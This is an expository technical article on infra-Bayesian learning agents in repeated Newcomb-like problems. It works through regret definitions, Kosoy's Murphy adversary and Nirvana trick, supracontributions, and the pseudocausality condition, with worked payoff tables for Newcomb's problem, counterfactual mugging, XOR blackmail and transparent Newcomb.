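# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents in Newcomb-like decision problems

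## Repeated predictor problems and the failure of ordinary learners

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the core idea in public research notes in 2019 and developed it with Alexander Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses, each of which is a single probability distribution that fully describes the world. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses sets of distributions and judges a plan by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set.

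Kosoy argues that such an agent also does well in Newcombian problems, at least those that meet a condition she calls pseudocausality. In a Newcombian problem, a predictor knows the agent's policy, so what the agent observes may depend on the whole policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. Regret measures how well a learning agent does in such a problem. It is roughly the gap between the agent's results and those of an agent that knew the rules from the start.

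### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor, Omega, puts the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box. Omega's predictions are always correct unless stated otherwise.

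| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever prediction Omega makes, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But if Omega predicts perfectly, only the two outcomes in which its prediction matches the agent's choice can occur, and the one-boxer's outcome is far better.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only the effects of its action, so it takes both boxes, because their contents are already settled. An agent that follows evidential decision theory considers what to expect given that it has chosen the action, so it takes one box. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that is best as judged before any observation, which also means taking one box. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the same choices as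 UDT in all the examples used here.

### Why play it more than once

Philosophers usually pose Newcomb-like problems as a single choice for someone who already knows the rules. Kosoy objects that this skips the question of how anyone could learn those rules. Decision theories also disagree about what a belief is. Causal decision theory uses a causal diagram, evidential decision theory uses a joint distribution over actions and outcomes, and UDT perhaps uses something like a computer program in which the agent looks for copies of itself. An agent has to get its beliefs from somewhere, so Kosoy wants them to be at least something it could learn. Learning requires evidence, and the simplest way to supply it is to repeat the same problem.

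Repetition also lets an outside observer measure the agent's performance. Newcomb's problem is described from a third-person view, in which we are told that Omega can predict the agent, while the agent sees only boxes and money. An observer can count the money the agent collects without considering what it believes about causation.

One objection is that studying repeated play changes the subject, because much of the interest in UDT comes from one-off cases. Kosoy's answer rests on the conjecture that learning algorithms are the core of intelligence and that even deductive reasoning is learned because it works. People who don't share this conjecture will find repeated play a weaker substitute for the original puzzle. Kosoy also suspects that two-boxing would lose much of its intuitive appeal if the experiment were repeated every day and one-boxers kept leaving with more money.

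### Regret and what it takes to learn

One run of the problem is an episode, and each episode ends with a loss between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, based on the history so far and the agent's latest action. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of environments it treats as candidates. If the true environment is in the class, the situation is realizable.

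Write L(π, μ) for the expected loss per episode of policy π in environment μ. Ordinary regret is then

Regret(π, μ) = L(π, μ) − min over π′ of L(π′, μ).

The second term is what an agent could achieve if it knew μ. A learner needs some episodes to find out about μ, so its regret is rarely zero, but its average regret may shrink as the number of episodes grows. A hypothesis class is learnable if one learning algorithm brings average regret towards zero in every environment in the class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of a class that is not learnable, which contains two environments. In one of them, a certain first move leads to heaven (the lowest loss for ever after) and the alternative leads to hell. In the other, the moves are swapped. No policy does well in both, because a wrong first move can't be undone. Repeating a problem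 in fresh episodes avoids this difficulty.

Learnability doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) restates a standard regret bound for the simplest case, in which an agent picks one of k arms each round and receives a random reward (rather than a loss) between −1 and 1 from a distribution fixed for that arm. A well-known algorithm picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its average reward, and its total expected regret over N rounds stays below 8√(kN ln N) + 3k. With two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 42,000, or 0.04 per round.

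A hypothesis may have the right optimal policy even though no agent could learn it, and an agent may eventually learn a hypothesis even though nobody can state how quickly. The correctness of the optimal policy, learnability, and a learning rate therefore have to be shown separately, since evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

### An ordinary learner meets Omega

A plain reinforcement learner is a program that tries its actions, records the reward that follows each, and increasingly picks the action with the better record. In repeated Newcomb's problem, it gets $1,000,000 each time it one-boxes and $1,000 each time it two-boxes, so after a handful of tries it settles on one-boxing. Kosoy claims that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm does the same.

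This is a bit surprising, since one could easily describe such a program as a causal decision theorist, choosing actions for their effects. But it has to infer those effects from correlations, and Omega's foresight perfectly correlates the action with the contents of the box. The learner treats that correlation exactly as it would treat a cause.

Counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy described in an interview on the podcast AXRP, is harder. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100, which the agent can refuse to pay. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay expects to gain $499,950 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $100), and one that would refuse expects nothing. A follower of UDT pays, but followers of causal and evidential decision theory refuse, because by the time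 Omega asks, the coin has landed heads and paying gains them nothing.

When the same reinforcement learner faces counterfactual mugging a thousand times, about 500 episodes come up heads. In each of those, paying ends the episode at −$100 and refusing ends it at $0, so the learner soon stops paying. The million arrives only in tails episodes, where the learner has no decision to make and so no action to credit. The learner ends up earning about $0 per episode, and its records contain no sign of a mistake.

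### When Omega knows only the odds

The good result in Newcomb's problem depends on what exactly Omega predicts. The Omega described so far foresees the action itself, even if the agent acts on a coin flip. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied a predictor that reacts to the probabilities with which the agent chooses, without knowing how any particular draw will come out. They point out that if the predictor instead foresees the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process, which is consistent with Kosoy's claim about one-boxing. They think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone who has its source code can work out the probabilities.

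Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs, again in rewards. One-boxing brings 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty. Two-boxing brings 15 or 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then draws. One-boxing therefore has an expected reward of 10p and two-boxing 10p + 5. Two-boxing looks better by 5 at every p. The policy as a whole, however, earns

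p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy is always to one-box, for a reward of 10.

Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner, which estimates the expected reward of each action and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. The theorem assumes that the estimates become accurate in the limit, which for the common algorithms requires the learner to keep exploring. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, since an agent known to one-box would get 15 by taking both boxes. The only ratifiable policy is always two-boxing, so a value-based learner that converges in this problem earns 5, half of what it would earn by always one-boxing.

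The theorem does not guarantee that the learner converges. In Death in Damascus, another of the paper's examples, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death, who knows the agent's odds, goes to each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets a reward of 0 if it meets Death and 10 if it avoids him. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city with probability 1/2. But a learner that usually picks the city it currently rates higher and occasionally explores never mixes evenly, so its policy can't converge. Exploration also matters in Newcomb's problem, where a learner that stops trying the second box early may keep one-boxing because it never discovers the extra reward from that box.

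In Kosoy's framework, policies are deterministic, and an agent that wants to randomize picks a random-number generator as its action and then observes the result. This leaves open the possibility that the generator is biased or that Omega can foresee its output.

A learner could score whole policies instead of single actions. If it always pays in counterfactual mugging for a thousand episodes and always refuses for another thousand, it earns about $500 million more in the first thousand. Bell and colleagues mention this kind of learning as a way around the problem in principle, but leave open how practical it is. The number of policies is an obvious worry, since two actions and only ten possible sequences of observations already give 1,024 deterministic policies.

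### Too big for its own hypotheses

A more sophisticated learner might keep explicit hypotheses about its environment, including Omega, and reason its way to the right policy. Kosoy argues in the AXRP interview that the true environment cannot be among those hypotheses. An agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation to run than the agent itself. An exact description of a world containing Omega must include Omega's prediction of the agent, which takes about as much computation as the agent does. Self-reference is also a problem, because an agent that had a forecast of its own action could read it and do the opposite.

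An ordinary learner can succeed in the simplest case, repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect Omega. This problem behaves just like a machine with two buttons, one paying $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, and that environment fits into almost any hypothesis class. Counterfactual mugging has no equivalent this simple within an episode, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

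Predictors are only one source of the difficulty. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that realizability is unrealistic for any agent in the physical world, because a family of distributions that included an exact description of physics would be intractably large. Without realizability, the usual theorems showing that a Bayesian's predictions converge to what happens no longer apply.

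### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by allowing hypotheses to be incomplete. For example, every second bit in an infinite sequence might be zero while the rest follow no computable pattern. A Bayesian must assign a distribution to the other bits, and that distribution will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian agent could instead take as its hypothesis the set of all distributions under which every second bit is zero, then learn and use that pattern.

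Kosoy takes these sets from imprecise probability, an older field where they are called credal sets. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members and every limit of a sequence of them. With two possible outcomes, it amounts to an interval of probabilities.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two arms, each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round in ways the agent can't foresee. If a missed payment counts as a loss of 1, the worst-case expected loss is 0.7 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes the second. A Bayesian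 agent must first choose a prior over the intervals. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior also leads to the second arm, so the example shows a difference in what the agents must assume more than in what they do.

For the general definition, let a hypothesis H assign to each policy π a credal set H(π) of distributions over what happens. Let W(π, H) be the highest expected loss under any distribution in H(π). Infra-Bayesian regret is

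Regret(π, H) = W(π, H) − min over π′ of W(π′, H).

Always taking the first arm has a regret of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 per round, and always taking the second has none. Appel and Kosoy express the same quantity in rewards over T rounds. They multiply the best reward that an action can guarantee by T, then subtract the agent's lowest expected total reward across all environments consistent with the hypothesis. Taking the first arm for a thousand rounds gives a regret of 400 − 300 = 100.

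This standard is lenient. If the first arm actually pays 70% of the time and the second 40%, an agent that sticks to the second arm has an ordinary regret of 0.3 a round but an infra-Bayesian regret of zero. Having many hypotheses makes the standard more demanding, because several may be true at once and the agent aims for low regret under all of them. For example, if another hypothesis puts the first arm's chance of paying between 0.6 and 0.7, and the arm does stay in that range, low regret requires an average reward of about 0.6 instead of 0.4. Appel and Kosoy make the general point that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns at least about as much as the best guarantee under any true hypothesis.

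Aryal and colleagues also ran their program on Newcomb's problem, with rewards of 10 or 0 for one-boxing and 11 or 1 for two-boxing, against a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities with accuracy α. The program compares whole policies and one-boxes once α exceeds 0.55. This threshold is correct because moving from never to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1, which is worth 10(2α − 1), and gives up a sure 1. But they had built in the reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so the program had nothing to learn. An agent that had to learn these would need a hypothesis that ties Omega's prediction to its own policy without simulating Omega. Kosoy's 2019 construction is designed to provide one, using an imaginary adversary that has to guess what the agent will do.

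## 2019 to 2022: an adversary that must guess the agent's policy

Kosoy described the construction in a short note in 2019. At the time, she called her agents "quasi-Bayesian" and their hypotheses "incomplete models", but the approach later became infra-Bayesianism. She treated an incomplete hypothesis as a zero-sum game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law. Murphy decides whatever the hypothesis leaves open and always tries to make the agent do badly.

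### Murphy takes Omega's place

In a Newcombian problem, the hypothesis doesn't specify Omega's prediction. Whenever Omega would predict an action, Murphy instead makes a guess that the agent can't see. The hypothesis therefore doesn't have to contain the simulation of Omega that made an exact description too big for the agent.

Letting the adversary, Murphy, guess the agent's policy does not by itself give the right answer in Newcomb's problem. If Murphy may guess anything, Murphy will always guess two-boxing, which leaves the opaque box empty. One-boxing then yields $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes.

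Kosoy's solution, the Nirvana trick, gives the agent an infinite or very large reward if it reaches the situation Murphy guessed about and acts differently from the guess. If the guess is correct, the rewards are unchanged. Murphy tries to minimize the agent's reward, so he now guesses correctly. One-boxing then guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. It behaves as if its action controlled the guess, which is what FDT is meant to achieve.

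Earlier attempts to get this behaviour required the agent to find every copy of itself, and anything "logically correlated" with it, in an objective description of the world and imagine controlling those parts. According to Kosoy, nobody found a rigorous definition of this that handles all the standard problems. Her agent learns a subjective description instead of an objective one, and this description already includes what would happen if the agent acted differently.

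### Counterfactual mugging as a game

The note works through repeated counterfactual mugging, using rewards instead of losses. The prize is worth 1 and the payment costs 0.1. At the start of each episode, Murphy guesses whether the agent would pay, and then a fair coin is flipped. On tails, the agent gets 1 if Murphy guessed that it would pay and 0 otherwise, and the guess remains untested. On heads, Omega asks for the payment. The agent gets −0.1 for paying or 0 for refusing, plus 2 if its answer contradicts Murphy's guess. The agent observes only its reward and whether Omega asks for money.

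| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.1) = 0.45 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.9 = 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Agent refuses | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 | 0 |

In both rows, Murphy does best by guessing correctly, and the agent pays because 0.45 is more than 0. Without the extra 2, a wrong guess would leave a paying agent with −0.05 and a refusing agent with 0.5. Murphy would then guess "refuse" whatever the agent did, and the agent would refuse, since 0 is better than −0.05.

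A bonus of 1 is enough here only because heads comes up half the time. If Omega asked for money in one episode out of a hundred and offered the prize in the other ninety-nine, a false guess of "refuse" would rarely be exposed, and the bonus would have to be at least 99 to deter it. If the agent never got a chance to prove the guess false, no finite bonus would be enough. This happens in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The pseudocausality condition excludes such cases.

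The game also shows how an agent could get evidence about a payment that depends on what it would have done. An ordinary learner can't attribute the payment in tails episodes to any action. Under Kosoy's hypothesis, an agent that always pays should earn at least 0.45 per episode on average. If it pays for a long time and earns clearly less, the hypothesis is probably false and the agent can try others. Kosoy says that an agent that learns an incomplete hypothesis converges to the reward the hypothesis guarantees. The worked game proves only that paying is the best policy under the hypothesis, not that the agent's reward converges.

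She applies the same game to logical counterfactual mugging, in which Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent can't work out in time. Such a fact is pseudorandom for the agent, which can't tell it apart from a coin flip and so pays here too.

### Predictors that err and agents that randomize

A reader of the note objected that if Omega sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will sometimes see the reward that follows a mistake, so its hypothesis can't assign a fictitious reward to that outcome. In reply, Kosoy models an imperfect predictor as a perfect one plus random noise. Murphy still guesses, and the agent still gets the huge reward if the guess is false, but noise now affects what Omega does with the guess. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem Omega acts on the opposite of its prediction 10% of the time. One-boxing then has an expected reward of $900,000 and two-boxing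 $101,000. The agent one-boxes, and an occasional empty box doesn't contradict its hypothesis.

Agents that randomize are harder to handle. If Omega predicts only the probability of one-boxing, as in the version Bell and colleagues studied, no single action can show that the prediction was wrong. Kosoy replaces the check on each guess with a statistical test over many episodes, which she describes as a gambler betting against Omega.

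In each episode, the gambler bets a dollar that the agent will one-box. If Omega gave one-boxing a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent one-boxes and loses the dollar when it two-boxes. If p is correct, the expected gain is

p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0.

If the gambler keeps getting richer, that is evidence that Omega's forecasts are wrong. Kosoy uses a family of hypotheses. Under hypothesis n, the gambler's winnings always stay below n dollars. If Omega is accurate, at least one of these hypotheses should be true, and the agent can learn it.

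If the agent always one-boxes, the gambler never loses, and Murphy can keep the gambler's winnings below n only if p approaches 1 quickly enough. With Bell and colleagues' rewards, a one-boxer expects 10p per episode, so its total shortfall from 10 per episode is less than 10n, because 1 − p is never larger than 1/p − 1. For n = 5, that is less than 0.05 per episode over a thousand episodes. If the agent always two-boxes, the gambler only loses, so Murphy can set p to 0 and hold the agent to 5 per episode. The agent therefore prefers to one-box, whereas a value-based learner that converges in this problem ends up two-boxing. For other Newcombian problems, Kosoy has the gambler bet on the agent following the FDT policy.

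Her sketch should start the gambler with $1 and end the betting when the money runs out. Otherwise, if an agent chooses its actions at random with fixed probabilities, a gambler who can keep betting a dollar forever will eventually win more than any limit by luck, even if Omega is accurate. With this change, if the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler ever has n dollars is at most 1 in n.

### Objections to the trick

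In her 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Some readers of her work doubted that the Nirvana trick solves anything.

One of them pointed out that Newcomb's problem already specifies the reward for a wrong prediction. An agent that one-boxes when Omega predicted two-boxing gets nothing. If Kosoy changes that reward to infinity, she may be formalizing a different problem.

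Kosoy replied that in the repeated problem the agent learns to get the highest reward available, so an outside observer must concede that it behaves rationally, however it represents the world internally. She also thinks it is a mistake to expect counterfactuals to have a meaning that doesn't depend on the observer. The agent believes that it would reach Nirvana if it acted against Omega's prediction. From Omega's point of view, the agent would get nothing and discover that its beliefs were wrong. For a third party who knows that Omega predicts perfectly, there is no answer to what would happen, because the event has probability zero.

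This seems right for a perfect Omega, since changing the reward for something that never happens can't change what the agent earns. The reader who objected more or less accepted this and suggested a version with no fictitious rewards, in which Omega's rules stay the same and a third person, Bob, offers a billion dollars to anyone who proves Omega wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case then one-boxes. But the reader still wanted to know why anyone should plan for the worst case.

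Kosoy's main defence is that worst-case planning gives useful guarantees. She thinks of an incomplete hypothesis as a property that the environment might have. If the environment has that property and the agent can learn it, the agent's long-run expected reward will be at least what the property guarantees. Another reader asked whether an agent that assumes the best case, and expects an infinite punishment for every false prediction, would work as well. Kosoy agreed that this agent would make the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but said best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee.

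Kosoy also gives a more general argument. Suppose we want an agent whose long-run expected reward in each environment μ is at least some target f(μ), such as what a particular reference policy would earn in μ, or the best possible reward minus some permitted regret. She shows that this requirement amounts to asking a worst-case agent to learn a suitable class of hypotheses. With the Nirvana trick, the target can also depend on the agent's own policy, because Murphy has to guess the policy correctly. We could then require, for example, that no change of a certain kind would improve the policy.

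The argument suggests that worst-case planning is more a way of specifying requirements than an expression of pessimism. But as Kosoy admits, a framework that can express nearly any requirement gives little guidance on what an agent should do. Its substantive claims have to come from proofs about which hypotheses an agent can learn and how much data and computation it needs. In the same discussion, she said she didn't know whether a more philosophical defence was possible, like the theorems that derive expected-utility maximization from axioms about preference.

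Another reader objected more bluntly that the trick adds cases with infinite reward only so that the agent will ignore them, and that we could just cross them out by hand. On this view, infra-Bayesianism contributes nothing to the solution, because the trick already builds in the result.

Kosoy replied that she no longer needed the infinite reward and that the complaint misses the role of learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated Newcombian problems, but Kosoy says that an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it, assuming pseudocausality.

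I think the complaint is fair for the worked examples, where whoever writes the hypothesis specifies that Omega predicts the agent. It is weaker against a learner that starts with many hypotheses and has to discover which of them hold. The examples can't show how much weaker, because that depends on the learning results.

### Letting the probability vanish

The later version crosses out the contradictory cases, but must do so carefully because a false guess may be contradicted in only some outcomes. Suppose Murphy guesses "refuse" in counterfactual mugging and the agent's policy is to pay. The agent's action contradicts the guess if the coin lands heads, but nothing contradicts it on tails. Crossing out the heads branch leaves a total probability of ½.

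Kosoy's framework leaves the total at ½. A contribution on a finite set of outcomes X is a function θ that assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to at most 1. The missing part, 1 − Σθ(x), is the probability of a logical contradiction. The expected loss is Σθ(x)L(x), as for an ordinary distribution, so the missing part adds no loss. Since 0 is the best possible loss, a contradiction counts as a perfect outcome for the agent, so Murphy still has a reason to avoid false guesses, even without an infinite reward.

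Hypotheses now use supracontributions, which are sets of contributions, in place of credal sets. A supracontribution is closed and convex, and it contains the zero contribution, in which all the probability is missing. It is also downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. These smaller contributions never raise the expected loss, so including them doesn't affect the worst case.

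A Newcombian problem with a fixed number of steps per episode consists of a loss function and a rule ν. Given a policy and the observations so far, ν returns a distribution over the next observation. The construction turns this into a hypothesis for the agent by using a supra-POMDP. In an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a hidden state changes at random depending on the agent's action, and the agent sees only an observation. In a supra-POMDP, each state and action lead to a supracontribution over next states, and Murphy chooses from it.

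Here the state consists of a guessed policy and the observations so far in the episode. The agent sees only the latest observation. Murphy starts by choosing any policy as his guess, and three rules govern what follows:

1. If the agent's action agrees with the guessed policy, the guess stays the same and ν supplies the distribution of the next observation, as if the guess were the agent's real policy.
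2. If the action disagrees with the guessed policy, all the probability on that branch vanishes and the process stops there.
3. When the episode ends, Murphy chooses a new guess for the next one.

For counterfactual mugging with a payment of $100 and a prize of $10,000, we can set the loss at 0 for winning the prize, 1 for paying and 0.99 for ending with nothing. If the agent pays, a correct guess gives an expected loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and a false guess gives ½ × 0.99 = 0.495 because the heads branch adds no loss. If the agent refuses, a correct guess gives 0.99 and a false guess gives 0. The worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for paying and 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

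The remaining probability must not be scaled back up to 1. If it were, a false guess against a paying agent would give a loss of 0.99, the same as refusing, and the agent would have no reason to pay.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.495 is narrow, and if heads were rarer, Murphy would prefer to guess falsely. If heads had a probability of 1%, a false guess of "refuse" against a paying agent would give a loss of about 0.98 in a single episode, compared with 0.01 for a correct guess. Repeated false guesses work against him, because the probability that vanishes with each one never returns. After 500 false guesses in a row, less than 1% of the probability would be left. A later theorem makes this effect precise.

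Kosoy acknowledges that under this decision rule, adding the same constant to every loss can change the agent's choice. A contradiction always counts as zero loss, so raising all the other losses makes it more attractive by comparison. A very large constant has much the same effect as the very large reward in the 2019 note.

### XOR blackmail

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging reward an agent for giving something up, but in XOR blackmail the agent does better by refusing to pay. The agent's house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the agent would pay. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the agent would pay, or there are termites and the agent would not pay.

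An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever it has no termites, which is 99% of the time, while an agent that would refuse gets it only when it has termites. An agent following evidential decision theory pays, because payment after a letter is a sign that the house is sound. An agent following causal decision theory refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. A plain reinforcement learner would learn to pay, because in its records paying after a letter costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000.

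With a loss of 1 for termite damage and 0.001 for the payment, an agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Refusing is better by 0.00099, or $990, per episode, since neither policy changes how often termites appear.

The supra-POMDP gives the same values:

| | Murphy guesses "pay" | Murphy guesses "refuse" | Worst case |
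|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Murphy gains nothing from a false guess. If the agent pays and Murphy guesses "refuse", there is a 99% chance of no letter and no termites, with no loss. In the other 1%, a letter arrives and the agent pays, which contradicts the guess and removes that branch. If the agent refuses and Murphy guesses "pay", the letter arrives 99% of the time, and the agent's refusal removes that 99%. Only the 1% chance of termites without a letter remains, for a loss of 0.01.

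The same comparison holds for any number of episodes. An agent with this supra-POMDP among its hypotheses must therefore learn to refuse to pay to achieve low regret on it, even though paying would seem better judging by the agent's own records of letters and payments.

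## 2020 to 2025: which problems can be learned, and the dispute with updateless decision theory

Murphy has a reason to guess correctly only if the agent's actions can expose a false guess. In some problems they can't, and an infra-Bayesian agent may then settle for far less than it could get. Appel and Kosoy began to map these cases in 2020 and 2021 by distinguishing three kinds of hypothesis:

- Under a causal hypothesis, what the agent sees depends only on the actions it has taken so far.
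- Under a pseudocausal hypothesis, the agent can also rule out whole histories by acting in a way that contradicts them.
- Under an acausal hypothesis, what the agent sees may depend on its entire policy, including its responses to observations it never makes.

Counterfactual mugging needs only a pseudocausal hypothesis, which can consist of two lotteries. In the first, the coin lands heads and the agent pays, or it lands tails and the agent wins the prize. In the second, the coin lands heads and the agent refuses, or it lands tails and the agent gets nothing. Murphy picks the lottery. An agent that pays when asked contradicts the heads outcome of the second lottery, even though neither lottery includes a policy or a predictor.

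The 2021 work is also relevant to the complaint that the Nirvana trick is artificial. Appel started with a description of the world's whole history that did not treat the agent's choices separately, then converted it in the most obvious way into a hypothesis about what the agent would see under each policy. The conversion itself produced the trick's huge reward for contradicting the hypothesis. The trick also translates pseudocausal hypotheses faithfully into causal ones. For acausal hypotheses, Appel found only a looser translation, which uses a family of weakened versions of pseudocausality.

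### When a worse policy looks like the best one

The definition of pseudocausality from 2025 applies to decision problems instead of hypotheses. Let ν^π be the distribution over the outcomes of an episode when the agent follows policy π, where an outcome is the full sequence of actions and observations. The support, supp(ν^π), contains the outcomes with non-zero probability. Let C_π be the set of all outcomes in which every action is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations. A Newcombian problem ν is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

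if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is also optimal.

In words, if an agent following π only ever does what π* would have done in the same situation, then π must be as good as π*. A problem fails the condition if, for each optimal policy, some worse policy never visibly departs from it.

Newcomb's problem passes easily, because a two-boxer takes both boxes and a one-boxer never does.

### The full box that never appears

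In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the large box holds the million before it chooses, so a policy must specify one choice for an empty box and one for a full box. In the version that causes trouble, Omega fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box if it saw the box full. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| If empty | If full | What really happens | True loss | Worst case under the hypothesis |
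|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Full box, $1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | Full box, $1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| One-box | Two-box | Empty box, $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | Two-box | Empty box, $1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The two policies that one-box on a full box are optimal. But under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis, Murphy can guess that the agent would two-box on a full box, and so show it an empty one. Only the agent's response to a full box could prove that guess wrong, and Murphy never has to show it one. As long as he also guesses the agent's response to the empty box correctly, none of the probability vanishes.

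Always two-boxing therefore has an infra-Bayesian regret of zero and a true loss of 0.999. The policy in the second row also has zero regret, and the real Omega would pay an agent that followed it a million every time. But the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to prefer that policy to always two-boxing, because the worst case it allows is an empty box whichever policy the agent follows.

The formal condition fails for the same reason. An agent that always two-boxes sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as the second row's policy would on seeing one. Likewise, the third row's policy never acts differently from the first row's.

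Reversing Omega's rule removes the difficulty. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one, which earns $1,001,000 every time. To hurt this agent, Murphy has to guess that it would two-box on an empty box and then show it an empty box. The agent then one-boxes, so the guess is false. The infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy here, even though that policy depends on how it would respond to an empty box it never sees.

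### Adding a little noise

The full-box version becomes pseudocausal if Omega sometimes makes a mistake in the agent's favour, filling the large box with probability ε even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it full. An agent that always two-boxes will then sometimes take both boxes when the large one is full, which an optimal agent would never do.

Since $1,001,000 is now possible, the 2025 treatment rescales the losses. The loss is 0 for $1,001,000, 1/1001 for $1,000,000, 1000/1001 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. Take an agent that one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one. If Murphy guesses truthfully, the agent loses 1/1001 per episode. If he always guesses that it would two-box on a full box, a full box appears with probability ε in each episode and exposes him. The false guesses survive n episodes with probability (1 − ε)^n, so the agent's average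 loss is

(1000/1001) × (1 − ε)^n.

These losses imply that Murphy does worse by always guessing falsely than by always guessing truthfully when (1 − ε)^n falls below 1/1000. This happens after 66 episodes at ε = 0.1 and after 688 at ε = 0.01. For small ε, the number of episodes is roughly 6.9/ε, so it grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

Murphy can do better by mixing false and truthful guesses. If he guesses falsely k times in n episodes, the average loss is

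(1 − ε)^k × (1000k + n − k) / (1001n).

At ε = 0.1 and n = 66, his best choice is to guess falsely nine times. His average loss is then about 0.053, which is still more than fifty times the loss from guessing truthfully.

| ε | Episodes until always lying is worse than always telling the truth | Episodes until even one lie is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 8,992 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 98,902 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 998,002 |

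The agent doesn't have to wait this long to prefer the right policy. Always two-boxing has a worst-case loss of (1 − ε) × 1000/1001 per episode, no matter how many episodes there are, because a guess of "two-box" never contradicts what that agent does. At ε = 0.1, this loss is 0.899. The better policy has the same worst case over one episode, but over two its worst case falls to 0.809. At ε = 0.01, the worst cases for two episodes are 0.989 for always two-boxing and 0.979 for the better policy, a difference that might not matter to an agent that tolerates a small amount of regret.

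These numbers are for an agent that already holds the right hypothesis, so they exclude the time it would need to learn it. They do show that pseudocausality is a crude dividing line. The problem is pseudocausal if Omega errs once in a million episodes but not if Omega never errs, and few agents would play long enough to notice the difference.

### Which problems pass

The standard problems differ in whether a false guess that hurts the best policy leads to an observation where the agent can contradict it.

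| Problem | Harmful or potentially harmful false guess | What exposes it | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | "Two-box" | The agent takes one box | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | "Refuse" | The agent pays on heads | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | "Pay" | The agent refuses after a letter | Yes |
| Transparent Newcomb, empty-box version | "Two-box if empty" | The agent one-boxes on an empty box | Yes |
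| Transparent Newcomb, full-box version | "Two-box if full" | Nothing, because no full box appears | No |
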